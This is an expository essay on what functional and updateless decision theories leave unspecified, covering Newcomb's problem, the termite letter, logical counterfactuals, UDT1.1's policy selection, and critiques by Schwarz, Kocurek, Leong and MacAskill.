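# What functional and updateless decision theories leave unspecified

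## The theories and what a complete specification would contain

Decision theory studies how an agent with given beliefs and values ought to choose. Under its main theories, the agent should pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each would be if the agent took that option. The theories differ on what "would be if" means. The difference doesn't affect most everyday choices, but it matters when something else, such as a predictor or a copy of the agent, reliably matches the agent's choice without being caused by it.

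Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are closely related proposals for cases of that kind. Both theories grew out of discussions that began in 2009 on the web forum LessWrong. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, later developed them. An agent that follows either theory chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs.

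### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box. By the time the agent chooses, she has made her prediction and left.

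An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it. If the agent one-boxes, the predictor very probably foresaw it, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If the agent two-boxes, box B is very probably empty, so two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, and an EDT agent therefore takes one box.

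Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The agent's choice cannot change what is in box B. If p is the probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. So a CDT agent takes both boxes, the predictor foresees this, and the agent typically leaves with $1,000. Defenders of CDT accept this result and argue that the problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to the choice she foresees, not to the theory behind it, so anyone who predictably takes one box can get the $1,000,000.

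EDT agents get the million, but they also respond to correlations between their acts and the world that give them no control over anything. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) shows this with a case that Yudkowsky and Soares retell with termites. An honest and accurate predictor learns whether an agent's house has an infestation that would cost $1,000,000. She sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house is sound and the agent will pay on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and the agent will refuse. Once the letter has arrived, paying is conclusive evidence of a sound house and refusing is conclusive evidence of termites, so an EDT agent pays. A CDT agent refuses, because paying does nothing about termites. Over many houses, agents who pay have just as many infestations as agents who refuse, and they lose $1,000 each time a letter comes.

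Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a single rule under which an agent both takes one box and refuses to pay for the letter.

### The three rules in one notation

They start from a formula for expected utility that all three theories share:

EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) · U(oⱼ)

Here a is an action, x is what the agent has observed, the oⱼ are the possible outcomes and U gives each outcome its value. The term P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) stands for the probability that outcome oⱼ would come about if the agent did a after observing x. The hooked arrow is a blank, and each theory is a way of filling it in. Writing V for the value of the outcome, E for the expectation, and "argmaxₐ" for "the action a that makes the following quantity largest", the three rules are:

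- EDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)
- CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's probability distribution. G is a graph whose arrows show what depends on what. The *do* operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Computing do(Z = z) means setting the variable Z to the value z, recomputing every variable downstream of Z along the arrows, and leaving all other variables unchanged.

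A CDT agent's graph of Newcomb's problem has an arrow from the act to the payoff but none from the act to the prediction, so intervening on the act does not change the probability that box B is full. An FDT agent's graph has an extra node for the output of the agent's decision function, with one arrow to the act and another to the prediction. The probability that box B is full is 0.99 if that node is set to "one-box" and 0.01 if it is set to "two-box". The expected payoffs are therefore $990,000 and $11,000, the same as under EDT. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, summarize the difference from CDT as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." In the termite case, the graph has no arrow from the decision function to the infestation, so the FDT agent refuses to pay.

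The FDT formula mentions itself, but it is not circular. On the right-hand side, FDT(P, G, x) is a variable in the agent's model that stands for the function's output, whatever it turns out to be. On the left-hand side, it is the action the calculation produces. The agent needs a name for the output before computing it, and a standard technique in computability theory lets a program contain an accurate description of itself.

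### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation that these extra arrows represent subjunctive dependence. Two processes are related in this way when their results depend on the same computation, whether or not one causes the other. Their example is two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees one display 7336 can infer that the other does too, and no signal needs to pass between them. If a scribe in Paris writes down what the nearer calculator displays, her note also depends on the sum, through an ordinary cause. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. Coincidence is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colors are not related in this way, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green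 one.

On this view, an accurate predictor runs the same decision procedure as the agent it models, and so does a psychological twin. Consider two twins in separate rooms who must each cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation pays each of them $1,000,000 and mutual defection pays each $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. CDT agents hold the twin's choice fixed, so they defect and collect $1,000 each. An FDT agent cooperates because it treats both choices as the same output of one procedure.

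### Outputs that are logically impossible

A calculator that correctly adds 6288 and 1048 must give 7336. Likewise, a deterministic decision function is a fixed set of rules that leads to one output on a given input. Suppose that this output is "one-box". Then the statement "my function outputs two-box on this input" is false in every possible world, just as "6288 + 1048 = 3159" is. Yet the agent has to assign a value to two-boxing in order to reject it.

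A logical counterfactual, or what philosophers also call a counterpossible, is a claim about what would follow if a mathematical or computational fact were different. Unlike the condition in an ordinary counterfactual, such as "if I had dropped the glass, it would have broken", its condition could not have been true, and the usual tools fail to handle it. Conditional probability is undefined when the condition has probability zero, as Soares and Fallenstein point out, and an agent that knows its own function gives probability zero to every output but one. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so "if I two-box, I get a million" and "if I two-box, I get nothing" would both be true.

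Part of the problem disappears for an agent with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but has not yet worked out. A reasoner can have a program's source code and know all the laws of logic without knowing what the program outputs. Similarly, mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from this that "the difficulty here is technical rather than philosophical".

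The comparison is only partial, because no mathematician knows whether the conjecture is true, whereas an FDT agent facing Newcomb's problem, whom Yudkowsky and Soares name Fiona, is close to certain that she will one-box. She is therefore 99 per cent sure that box B is full. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that she still doesn't take both boxes because she does not hold the full box fixed when she considers two-boxing. For her to two-box, the function would have to output "two-box", and her graph ties the prediction to the function, so she imagines box B empty. This account of her reasoning is consistent, but it depends entirely on the graph, which must contain the right answer to a question about an impossible event before she consults it. Some writers hold that the impossibility is harmless because the counterfactual is a claim about the agent's incomplete model, not about a fact in the world.

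Yudkowsky and Soares find that an agent cannot avoid supposing impossible outputs by asking instead, "What if I made my decisions using some other function?" The question seems to involve no contradiction, since other functions do have other outputs. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem is modelling the function the agent really has. For the prediction to change with the choice, the agent must imagine every predictor of its real function behaving as though that function gave the other one's output, which is the same impossible supposition.

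### Updateless decision theory and its repair

The computer engineer Wei Dai reached a similar theory in a different way. *Towards a New Decision Theory*, his LessWrong post of August 2009, casts the reader as a program S that receives a string X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return a string Y. The world is also a program, or one of several candidate programs, and it contains calls to S. Choosing Y amounts to choosing how those programs run. If a world program also contains a different subroutine that always returns the same output as S, the choice of Y determines that subroutine's output too.

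McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, turned this into a formal definition of what Dai now calls UDT1. Let **E** be a list of execution histories, one for each world program, and let U be the agent's utility function over such lists. The remaining ingredient is a "mathematical intuition" M, a function that returns the probability M(X, Y, **E**) that the world programs would run as **E** describes if the algorithm returned Y on input X. On receiving X, the algorithm computes for each possible output

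EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, **E**) · U(**E**), summed over all lists **E**,

and returns the Y with the highest total.

UDT1 is called "updateless" because the agent never updates its beliefs on X, so it never sets the probability of a world to zero because of what it has seen. A world program that never calls S with the input X, and does not otherwise depend on the output, adds the same amount to the value of every option and so does not affect the choice. The results often match those of ordinary learning. In one of Dai's examples, an agent must state, ball by ball, the probability that the next ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white will be red. The best outputs are 1/2 for the first ball and 4/9 after one red, the same as for an agent that updates. The two methods give different answers when what the agent does after one observation affects what happens in worlds where it observes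 something else. This happens in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor asks for money after one result of a coin toss and would have paid the agent after the other result if the agent was willing to pay when asked.

UDT1 can fail to coordinate two copies of an agent that receive different inputs. Suppose one copy receives input 1 and the other receives input 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating, and each wins $10 if the choices differ and nothing if they match. When the copy with input 1 evaluates returning A, the payoff depends on what the same program returns on input 2, and the symmetry of the situation gives no reason to expect A or B. If M assigns each a probability of one half, both options are worth $5. The other copy faces the same tie. If the program breaks ties alphabetically, both copies return A and win nothing. They would win the money if M happened to assign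 a high probability to "A on 1, B on 2", but nothing in the definition of UDT1 requires M to do so.

Dai's repair, UDT1.1, followed in February 2010. The algorithm now ranges over whole policies, a policy being a full mapping from possible observations to actions. M takes a policy f in place of an input and an output, and the quantity to maximise becomes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, **E**) · U(**E**).

With two inputs and two outputs, there are four policies. "Always A" and "always B" are worth nothing, and the two that give different outputs for inputs 1 and 2 are worth $10 each. The copies are the same program and choose a policy without using their inputs, so they break the tie between the two good policies in the same way. Each copy then applies that policy to its own input, and their outputs differ.

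Soares and Fallenstein describe UDT as a combination of two ideas, choosing policies before updating and evaluating them by logical counterfactuals. FDT also relies on logical counterfactuals, but the 2017 formula selects one action for the input at hand rather than a policy, so it has the form of UDT1 and would have the same trouble with the two copies. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that selects policies, though as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in problems with several agents. Soares and Levinstein call FDT a generalization of Dai's theory and a successor to the "timeless decision theory" that Yudkowsky sketched in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* in 2009. A UDT agent uses M to find the consequences of each possible output, and an FDT agent uses the graph G for the same purpose.

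### What a specification must supply

A specification of a decision theory is a definition exact enough to determine the theory's choice in any decision problem, given the agent's beliefs and values. The formulas above come close to that. Apart from ties, an FDT agent's choice can be calculated from a distribution and a suitable graph, and a UDT1.1 agent's choice from a suitable M. Most of what is missing is a definition of a suitable graph or M.

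A complete specification would most obviously need a way to evaluate outputs that the agent will not give. Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked an operator that takes any logical sentence and returns the world as it would be if the sentence were true, but they concede that nobody knows how to define one. They therefore require that the agent be given the graph as an input, as a CDT agent is given a causal graph. Pearl worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but no one has done the same for subjunctive dependence, which Yudkowsky and Soares call "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of their theory. Dai likewise assumed that the agent had M, and he listed the handling of logical uncertainty as an open problem.

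Soares and Levinstein are the most direct about what is missing. They write that a full specification of FDT needs a non-trivial theory of logical counterfactuals and a theory of similarity between algorithms. The theory of similarity is needed because a real predictor seldom runs an exact copy of the agent. If she runs a decent approximation, her output should still vary with the agent's, and FDT needs some account of when it does and how closely. They add, fairly, that it is clear what the dependencies should be in the problems they discuss. But it is clear to the people drawing the graph, who have read in the problem's description that the predictor models the agent. CDT has a smaller gap of the same kind. Soares and Fallenstein observe that a detailed physical description of a machine contains transistors and no single node labelled "the agent's action", so a CDT agent also needs someone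 to draw its graph. An FDT agent's graph must also pick out algorithms from the physical processes that carry them out.

A specification also needs a rule for which information to ignore when choosing a policy. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will take only box B on seeing it full. The agent sees the million in box B. EDT and CDT agents update on what they see and take both boxes. Under FDT, the observation only determines which variable the agent intervenes on, so Fiona still compares a policy worth about $990,000 with one worth about $11,000, and leaves the $1,000 behind. The blog post *On Functional Decision Theory* rejects this, arguing that taking both boxes guarantees $1,000 more when both sums are visible, and that it isn't irrational just because most people who do it end up poorer.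 Even someone who agrees with Fiona has to specify which information she should ignore. She sets aside the sight of the box but uses her knowledge of the predictor's rule and 99 per cent record, which she must also have learned at some point. The formulas also don't settle whether the agent should treat a theorem it has proved as one of its starting beliefs or set it aside.

Last, a specification needs a rule for dealing with agents who reason the same way. UDT1.1 solves the problem of the two copies because identical programs break ties identically. If two programmers write the agents separately, one agent might settle on "A on 1, B on 2" and the other on "B on 1, A on 2". If the first then receives 1 and the second receives 2, both return A and they get nothing, even though each has followed an optimal policy.

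The problem is harder when agents have conflicting interests. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, due to Vladimir Slepnev, in which a person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars; otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the person perfectly. The person, who knows only that the agent is a very good predictor, writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, since any higher number would leave it with nothing. Although it is the better predictor, the agent gets only one dollar, and it would have done better against an opponent who could not count on being predicted. When both players can reason like this, each gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to, a situation known as a commitment race.

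## Counterfactuals as features of an agent's model

An agent still deciding in Newcomb's problem does not know what its decision function will output, so its model of the world is compatible with both one-boxing and two-boxing. Several writers think this removes the puzzle about logically impossible outputs. They treat "what would happen if I took both boxes?" as a question about the agent's incomplete model, which makes the counterfactual model-relative. In their view, the question no more requires an impossible world than "what if the coin landed heads?" does for someone who has not looked at the coin.

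### What a planner means by "could"

The idea is older than FDT. Yudkowsky (2008) used it in *Possibility and Could-ness* to explain how people can make choices in a deterministic world. The essay describes a simple planning program. A programmer gives it a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, each of which turns one state into another. The program keeps a list of states it has found a way to reach and extends the list by working out where further actions would lead. For example, if it can get from San Jose to San Francisco and from San Francisco to Berkeley, it adds Berkeley. Once the goal is on the list, the program has a plan. It has to treat every basic action as available, or it would have nothing to search through.

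Yudkowsky thinks that human brains do something similar, and that "I could do that" is how the label "reachable" feels from the inside. The label belongs to a person's map of the world. No arrangement of particles distinguishes a table with three apples that could have held four from one that could not have. A man who would never jump off a cliff can therefore say truthfully that he could jump if he wanted to, even if it is physically impossible that he will want to. In a comment below the essay, Yudkowsky added that a person can make a choice even when it was physically impossible to choose differently. Academic philosophers make a related argument, that determinism rules out a different kind of possibility from the kind free will needs. Knowles, in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, thinks they still underrate this argument.

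The same reasoning applies to logical impossibility. A decision algorithm has to suppose each possible output in turn and work out what would follow. All but one of these suppositions are false, but the algorithm cannot determine which one is true until it has finished running. An agent in Newcomb's problem therefore makes no mistake by considering two-boxing, even if its code guarantees that it will one-box.

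This explains why the agent may consider both options, but not what it should expect to follow from each. In Yudkowsky's planner, the programmer supplies the rule that maps each action to its result. CDT and FDT disagree about that rule in Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent treats the contents of box B as part of the starting state, while an FDT agent treats them as a result of its output.

### Erasing information

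Chris Leong's LessWrong post *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) gives a more detailed version. It starts from the opposite situation, where a reasoner knows too much. Given a complete description of an agent and its surroundings, only one output is consistent with the description, so the only answer to "what should the agent do?" is whatever it is going to do. To get a real decision problem, the reasoner has to forget some of the information, or pretend to. It then lists the consistent ways to complete the model, which Leong calls "raw counterfactuals", and picks the one with the highest utility.

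Leong applies this to the variant of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that sees $1,000,000 in box B must be a one-boxer, so it has no decision left to make. Leong erases the agent's decision and also the sight of the money, since anyone who knew about the money could deduce the decision. This leaves two consistent ways to fill in what was erased. Either a one-boxer sees a full box and gets $1,000,000, or a two-boxer sees an empty box and gets $1,000, so one-boxing is better.

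The predictor has to forecast what the agent would do on seeing a full box, but a two-boxer can never see one. Leong's solution is to have the predictor simulate the agent's response to an input that represents a full box. A program can receive such an input even if the situation it represents could not arise.

How much the reasoner should erase depends on what other decisions the agent will face. Suppose that a one-boxer can later choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and a two-boxer between nothing and $10 million. If the reasoner erases everything about how the agent decides, one-boxing no longer has a definite payoff, because some one-boxers would then take the $1,000 and others the $2,000. Leong therefore compares policies that cover all three decisions. The best policy that starts with one-boxing is worth $1,002,000, and the best that starts with two-boxing is worth $10,001,000.

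Leong contrasts his account with that of another LessWrong writer, Shminux, who holds that logical counterfactuals are "low-res". A coarse enough description of an agent fits several slightly different agents, which may choose differently. Leong agrees with most of this, but he wants the reasoner to forget specific facts that don't affect the outcome rather than simply add noise to the model. In Newcomb's problem, indiscriminate noise could also blur the relation between the agent and the predictor, which the answer depends on.

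### Two consistent models of Newcomb's problem

Suppose the agent will in fact one-box, and the predictor made her forecast by running a copy of the agent's decision function. A full description then includes three relevant facts: the agent's body takes one box, the copy's output was "one-box", and the two match. Any two of these facts imply the third, so a reasoner who leaves the agent's act open must also give up either the match or the copy's output.

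If the reasoner erases the body's output but not the copy's, it has to give up the match between them, and box B is full in every completion. If it erases both outputs and keeps the match, the contents of box B vary with the act.

| What the reasoner keeps | What the reasoner erases | Payoff for one-boxing | Payoff for two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copy's output | The body's output and the match | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
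| The match | The body's output and the copy's output | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

A model that holds the copy's output fixed gives CDT's answer, with two-boxing ahead by $1,000. A model that keeps the copy's output matched to the agent's choice gives FDT's answer, with one-boxing ahead by $999,000. Neither model contains a contradiction, so consistency alone is no reason to prefer one to the other.

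The LessWrong post *Counterfactuals, thick and thin* describes a simpler case with the same structure. Someone guesses heads and the coin lands tails. If he had guessed tails, the coin would still have landed tails. But someone who held fixed the fact that the guess and the coin differ would conclude that it would have landed heads. People reject this conclusion because they have a causal model in which guesses don't affect coins. Nobody has such a model for logical uncertainty. The best available method, logical induction, assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them, but it yields only a joint distribution (a probability for each combination of facts). A joint distribution alone gives no reason to hold the coin fixed rather than the mismatch.

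Leong came close to this point in an earlier post, *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* (2018). Two players each choose A or B. They get 10 each if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. Player 1 is going to choose A. Someone tells player 2 either that both players will make the same choice or that player 1 will choose A. Player 2 chooses A in both cases, so both statements are true, and the cases differ physically only in what player 2 has heard. But player 2 treats player 1's choice as varying with its own if told that they will match, and as fixed if told that player 1 will choose A. Leong infers that logical counterfactuals depend more on a person's state of knowledge than on the physical world. That seems right for this game, where the difference is harmless because both models favor A. In Newcomb's problem the two models favor different acts, and the agent may know both what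 its copy outputs and that its own output will match.

Leong would reply that the model with a fixed prediction is not really consistent. He describes CDT as performing "world surgery," in which the agent is a one-boxer until the moment of decision, then magically takes both boxes. In a consistent story, the agent's past self would also have been different, and so would the forecast the predictor made by examining it. Leong allows that surgery is a useful shortcut, since it avoids the work of tracing every change back through time and gives the same answer in most problems. It fails in Newcomb's problem because the part of the past that has to change affects the payoff.

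This reply works if the predictor is perfect. But in the usual version she is wrong one time in a hundred, so an agent she expected to one-box can take both boxes without anything impossible happening. Schwarz, who wrote *On Functional Decision Theory*, denies that CDT involves the inconsistency Leong describes. He says that when we consider what would happen if you took one box, we imagine your decision function outputting one-boxing, not your body disobeying that function.

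Philosophers who have no interest in FDT face a similar problem. If the laws of nature are deterministic, a different act would seem to require either a violation of those laws or a different initial state of the universe. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, another post on Schwarz's blog, discusses Gallow's (2023) attempt to avoid both, which does not convince Schwarz. So Leong's view that the past must change with the act is one side of an open dispute.

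Leong's own repair of FDT also relies on information it doesn't supply. To consider a different output from a function f, he would look for another function, f′, that really does give that output and resembles f in other ways, rather than suppose that f itself gave it. The reasoner then substitutes f′ for f in every process that subjunctively depends on f. Leong says that the relevant similarities are "as of yet unstated". The reasoner also has to know already which processes depend on f, which in Newcomb's problem determines whether the copy changes.

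The same gap appears in a more general proposal, *sketch validity criterion for logical counterfactuals*. It counts a logical counterfactual as valid for an agent if and only if the counterfactual is consistent with what the agent knows. An agent that has not yet worked out its output can therefore suppose either output. The proposal adds that a supposition should change only the propositions that are "in some intuitive sense directly dependent" on it. This condition could decide between the two models of Newcomb's problem, but only for someone who already knows which propositions depend on which.

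Erasure can produce EDT's answers, depending on what the reasoner keeps. Suppose that in the termite case the reasoner keeps the fact that the letter has arrived, and erases both the agent's decision and the state of the house. Then either the house is sound and the agent pays $1,000, or the house has termites and the agent refuses and loses $1,000,000, so paying looks better. To get FDT's answer, which is to refuse, the reasoner has to erase the letter too and hold the state of the house fixed. If the house is sound, an agent that would refuse never receives a letter and saves $1,000. If it has termites, an agent that would refuse loses the same amount as one that would pay.

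Philosophers draw a related distinction between two kinds of conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a standard pair of examples. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because we know that somebody killed Kennedy. Few people who accept that conditional would accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" on the same basis. Supposing a refusal while keeping the letter is like the reasoning behind the first conditional. An undecided agent can make either kind of supposition about its output, so being undecided doesn't determine which kind it should use.

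### Changing the source code with the choice

Counterfactual nonrealism is the more radical position that there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. There are only the actions the agent takes and the observations it gets. While deciding, the agent doesn't yet know which action it will take, so it can look for conditionals such as "if I take both boxes, box B is empty" and use them to choose.

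These conditionals are material conditionals, which are true whenever the "if" part is false. Once the agent knows that it will one-box, every conditional about taking both boxes is true, so none is useful. An observer with more computing power may know the agent's choice before the agent does. This makes it hard for the observer to judge whether the agent chose well, because the observer can't use conditionals about the rejected options, even though the agent could while it was deciding.

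A rival proposal avoids this relativity by letting an agent's source code depend on its policy. Suppose a robot learns that its code is program A, takes action X, and later simulates A and finds that A always returns X in that situation. Under this proposal, if the robot had taken action Y, its programmers would have written a different program, B, and the robot would have found B when it inspected itself. The robot can therefore believe that it could have taken Y without supposing an impossible world in which A returns Y. In Newcomb's problem, if an agent that takes one box had taken both, its code would have been different, and the predictor would have examined that code and left the opaque box empty. The agent and the predictor's copy of it still match, so the copy's output changes with the agent's action.

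The problem is that a world in which the programmers wrote different code may differ in other ways too. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that going left gives a reward of 10 and going right gives a reward of 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine having code that goes right despite this experience. The most likely world with such code might be one where going right gives a reward of 100, and the agent would then go right because of a reward that doesn't exist in its own world. Defenders can answer that it is even stranger to imagine a reward-maximising program going right with its code unchanged. Even so, the proposal's originator later said that it works less well than she had thought.

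Some defenders of FDT go further and say that decision theory is about what source code to run, not about choices at all. The code is an ordinary common cause of the prediction and the act, so no backward causation is needed. On this view, using CDT to pick an agent's code before the agent enters the problem results in FDT.

They also use this idea to say that a prediction depends on the agent to the extent that it rests on a correlation that the choice of code could not break. Suppose 99 per cent of brown-eyed people one-box, 99 per cent of blue-eyed people two-box, and a predictor looks only at eye color. The best code then takes both boxes, because different code would not have changed the prediction. But if a predictor infers an agent's code from its past behavior, her prediction does depend on the code, even though she has never run it.

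An agent standing in front of the boxes is already running some code, however, and if it ever chose that code, it used earlier code to do so. The question makes more sense for a designer, and the answer depends on when she acts. A designer who follows CDT will install a program that one-boxes if she acts before the prediction. If she can replace the program after the predictor has filled the box, she will choose one that two-boxes and gain $1,000. These two cases correspond to the two models in the table.

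*Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* suggests a way to choose between models by looking at the world. Its example is a resistor, whose voltage and current change together. If the circuit has a voltage supply, turning the knob changes the voltage, and the current adjusts. If it has a current supply, the dependence is reversed. Someone has to look at the supply as well as the resistor to tell which model is correct. The post concludes that these counterfactuals are properties of the territory, since a person can go and make the change. Changing an agent's code before the prediction and changing it afterwards are also physical experiments, each with a definite result. But a deliberating agent can't determine from those results which experiment to imagine.

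### Supposing a different kind of agent

Two philosophers have tried to remove the impossibility by changing what the agent supposes. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent suppose something mathematically false, when it could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses A in the present problem. That proposition is contingent, because some possible agents choose A. Some of these agents may not follow FDT, but Schwarz doesn't see why that would matter. On his reading, the impossibility arises because Yudkowsky and Soares also assume that an FDT agent is certain that it follows FDT, and stays certain whatever else it supposes. He guesses that they have a reason for this assumption, but says they don't give one.

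His version can give different advice from FDT. In his own example, a man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make his life miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, the man might never have existed, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having the child. If he supposes only that he himself is the kind of person who stays childless, his father's choice need not change, and this reason for having the child disappears.

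The implications of Schwarz's supposition are less clear for the psychological twins, since someone has to decide whether the other twin belongs to the same "kind of agent". Newcomb's problem raises a similar question about when the agent became the kind it is. An agent that supposes it was always the two-boxing kind should expect an empty box, but it could also suppose that it became that kind after the prediction.

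Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* explains more exactly where the impossibility comes from. Kocurek favors CDT but grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument. His explanation relies on an ambiguity also found in "the winner of the race might have been taller", which can mean that a taller person might have won (*de dicto*) or that the person who actually won might have been taller (*de re*). Similarly, "the agent's algorithm might have output two-boxing" can mean that the agent might have had a different algorithm, which is possible, or that the function it actually has might have had a different output, which is impossible.

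Let δ be the function that the agent actually uses, let δ̂ be whichever function it uses in a given world, and let P(X ‖ Y) be the probability of X on the supposition that Y. Given some modest technical assumptions, Kocurek shows that the two readings come to the same thing if the agent satisfies a condition he calls Counterfactual Robustness:

P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ̂ outputs a) = P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ outputs a) = 1

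In words, the agent is certain that it would still be using the same function even if that function's output were a. People rarely meet this condition, because they have little insight into how they decide. Kocurek allows for exceptions, such as someone who learns her own algorithm through years of therapy or brain scans, or a theorist so convinced of one decision theory that she is sure she would follow it whatever it recommended.

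The condition is more plausible for artificial agents that can read their source code. These are the agents FDT was meant for, so the way out is least secure for them. But reading one's code is not enough to satisfy the condition. A robot that knows its code is A can still believe that it would have had code B if it had acted differently, as the proposal about policy-dependent source code recommends.

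Kocurek thinks the problem can be solved even for agents that satisfy the condition. Philosophers already have several theories of counterpossibles. Some add impossible worlds to the usual ranking of worlds by similarity, and others extend causal graphs with nodes for mathematical facts. Kocurek prefers to treat an impossible supposition as a change in how the agent interprets its own words.

He uses this to answer an objection from Schwarz, who worries that beliefs revised by an impossible supposition would no longer obey the laws of probability. If someone supposes "A and not A", both "A" and "not A" seem to get probability 1, but their probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek replies that the agent's "not" doesn't have to mean the same thing as the theorist's. The agent can accept both sentences in its own language while the theorist describes its beliefs with ordinary probabilities.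 He concedes that this is not a complete theory. There are vast numbers of possible reinterpretations, context determines which are reasonable, and so "in a sense, the problem of counterpossible lingers".

Kocurek also says that the *de dicto* reading is arguably enough to recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. That depends on reading "the predictor's copy" *de dicto* too, as a copy of whichever algorithm the agent has. If the phrase instead refers to the particular program that the predictor ran, that program's output stays the same when the agent supposes that it has a different algorithm, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one.

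## Deciding which other processes depend on the agent's decision

Once an FDT agent has its graph, choosing is a matter of arithmetic. But nobody has written down a procedure for producing the graph.

### How the graph leads to a choice

Yudkowsky and Soares model Newcomb's problem as a graph with variables for the output of Fiona's decision function, her act, the prediction, the contents of box B, the payoff, and whether the predictor is accurate this time. The predictor is accurate with probability 0.99. Her prediction matches the function's output if she is accurate and is the opposite if she isn't. Fiona sets the function's output to each option in turn, recomputes every variable downstream in the graph, and picks the option with the higher expected payoff.

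A computer could do all of this, but only because Yudkowsky and Soares had already drawn an arrow from the function to the prediction. The 0.99 is the predictor's track record, which is a correlation. They treat a similar correlation differently in the smoking lesion problem. There, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and usually gives them lung cancer. Fiona smokes, because her model doesn't make the cancer depend on her decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that a predictor builds a model of the agent and reasons about it, which a lesion does not. This distinction is sensible, but they based it on the story rather than the probabilities.

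An agent that had only a physical description of the world would itself have to find the objects that compute something, identify the function each one computes, and work out which of them would behave differently if the agent's own function had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares require the agent to imagine changes in everything that subjunctively depends on its output and in nothing else, but they set aside the question of how it does so. They are not sure that anyone can construct a satisfactory graph within Pearl's framework.

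The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) quotes a correspondent who doubts that FDT is really a rival to other decision theories. He suggests that it is a way of turning ambiguous stories about predictors into well-defined games, which game theorists could then solve by their usual methods. If he is right, FDT's main contribution is this modelling step, which includes deciding which processes depend on the agent's decision, and FDT has no procedure for it.

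Abram Demski, who works on logical uncertainty, replies that an FDT graph might sometimes be easier to learn than the causal graph that CDT needs. For example, a robot might play many rounds against an exact simulation of itself, which always does what the robot does. The robot might find it easier to conclude that it controls both than to discover that they run on separate computers with no causal link between them. Demski says that ordinary methods of causal learning would produce this result by accident and that there may be no principle behind it, so he doesn't claim that it solves the problem.

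### Whether two machines compute the same function

Identifying which processes depend on the agent's decision requires knowing which processes run the same computation. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill objects that there may be no fact about which function a physical process implements.

MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. For 2 + 2, the ordinary calculator displays "4" and the foreign one displays "–4". If people in the foreign country read the minus sign as we do, their calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign, so it runs a different algorithm from ours. If they use the sign to mark positive numbers, it runs the same algorithm in a different notation. The calculator's inner workings are the same in either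 case, so they don't determine which algorithm it runs. MacAskill thinks the same is true of a predictor's simulation of an agent. FDT would then recommend one-boxing on one interpretation of the simulation's symbols and two-boxing on another.

A comment on MacAskill's post answers that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that they match exactly once someone relabels the outputs. If a simulation outputs "deux boîtes" whenever the agent says "two boxes", the agent can still work out what the simulation will do. The agent can also ignore differences in power use or speed, because the payoff doesn't depend on them.

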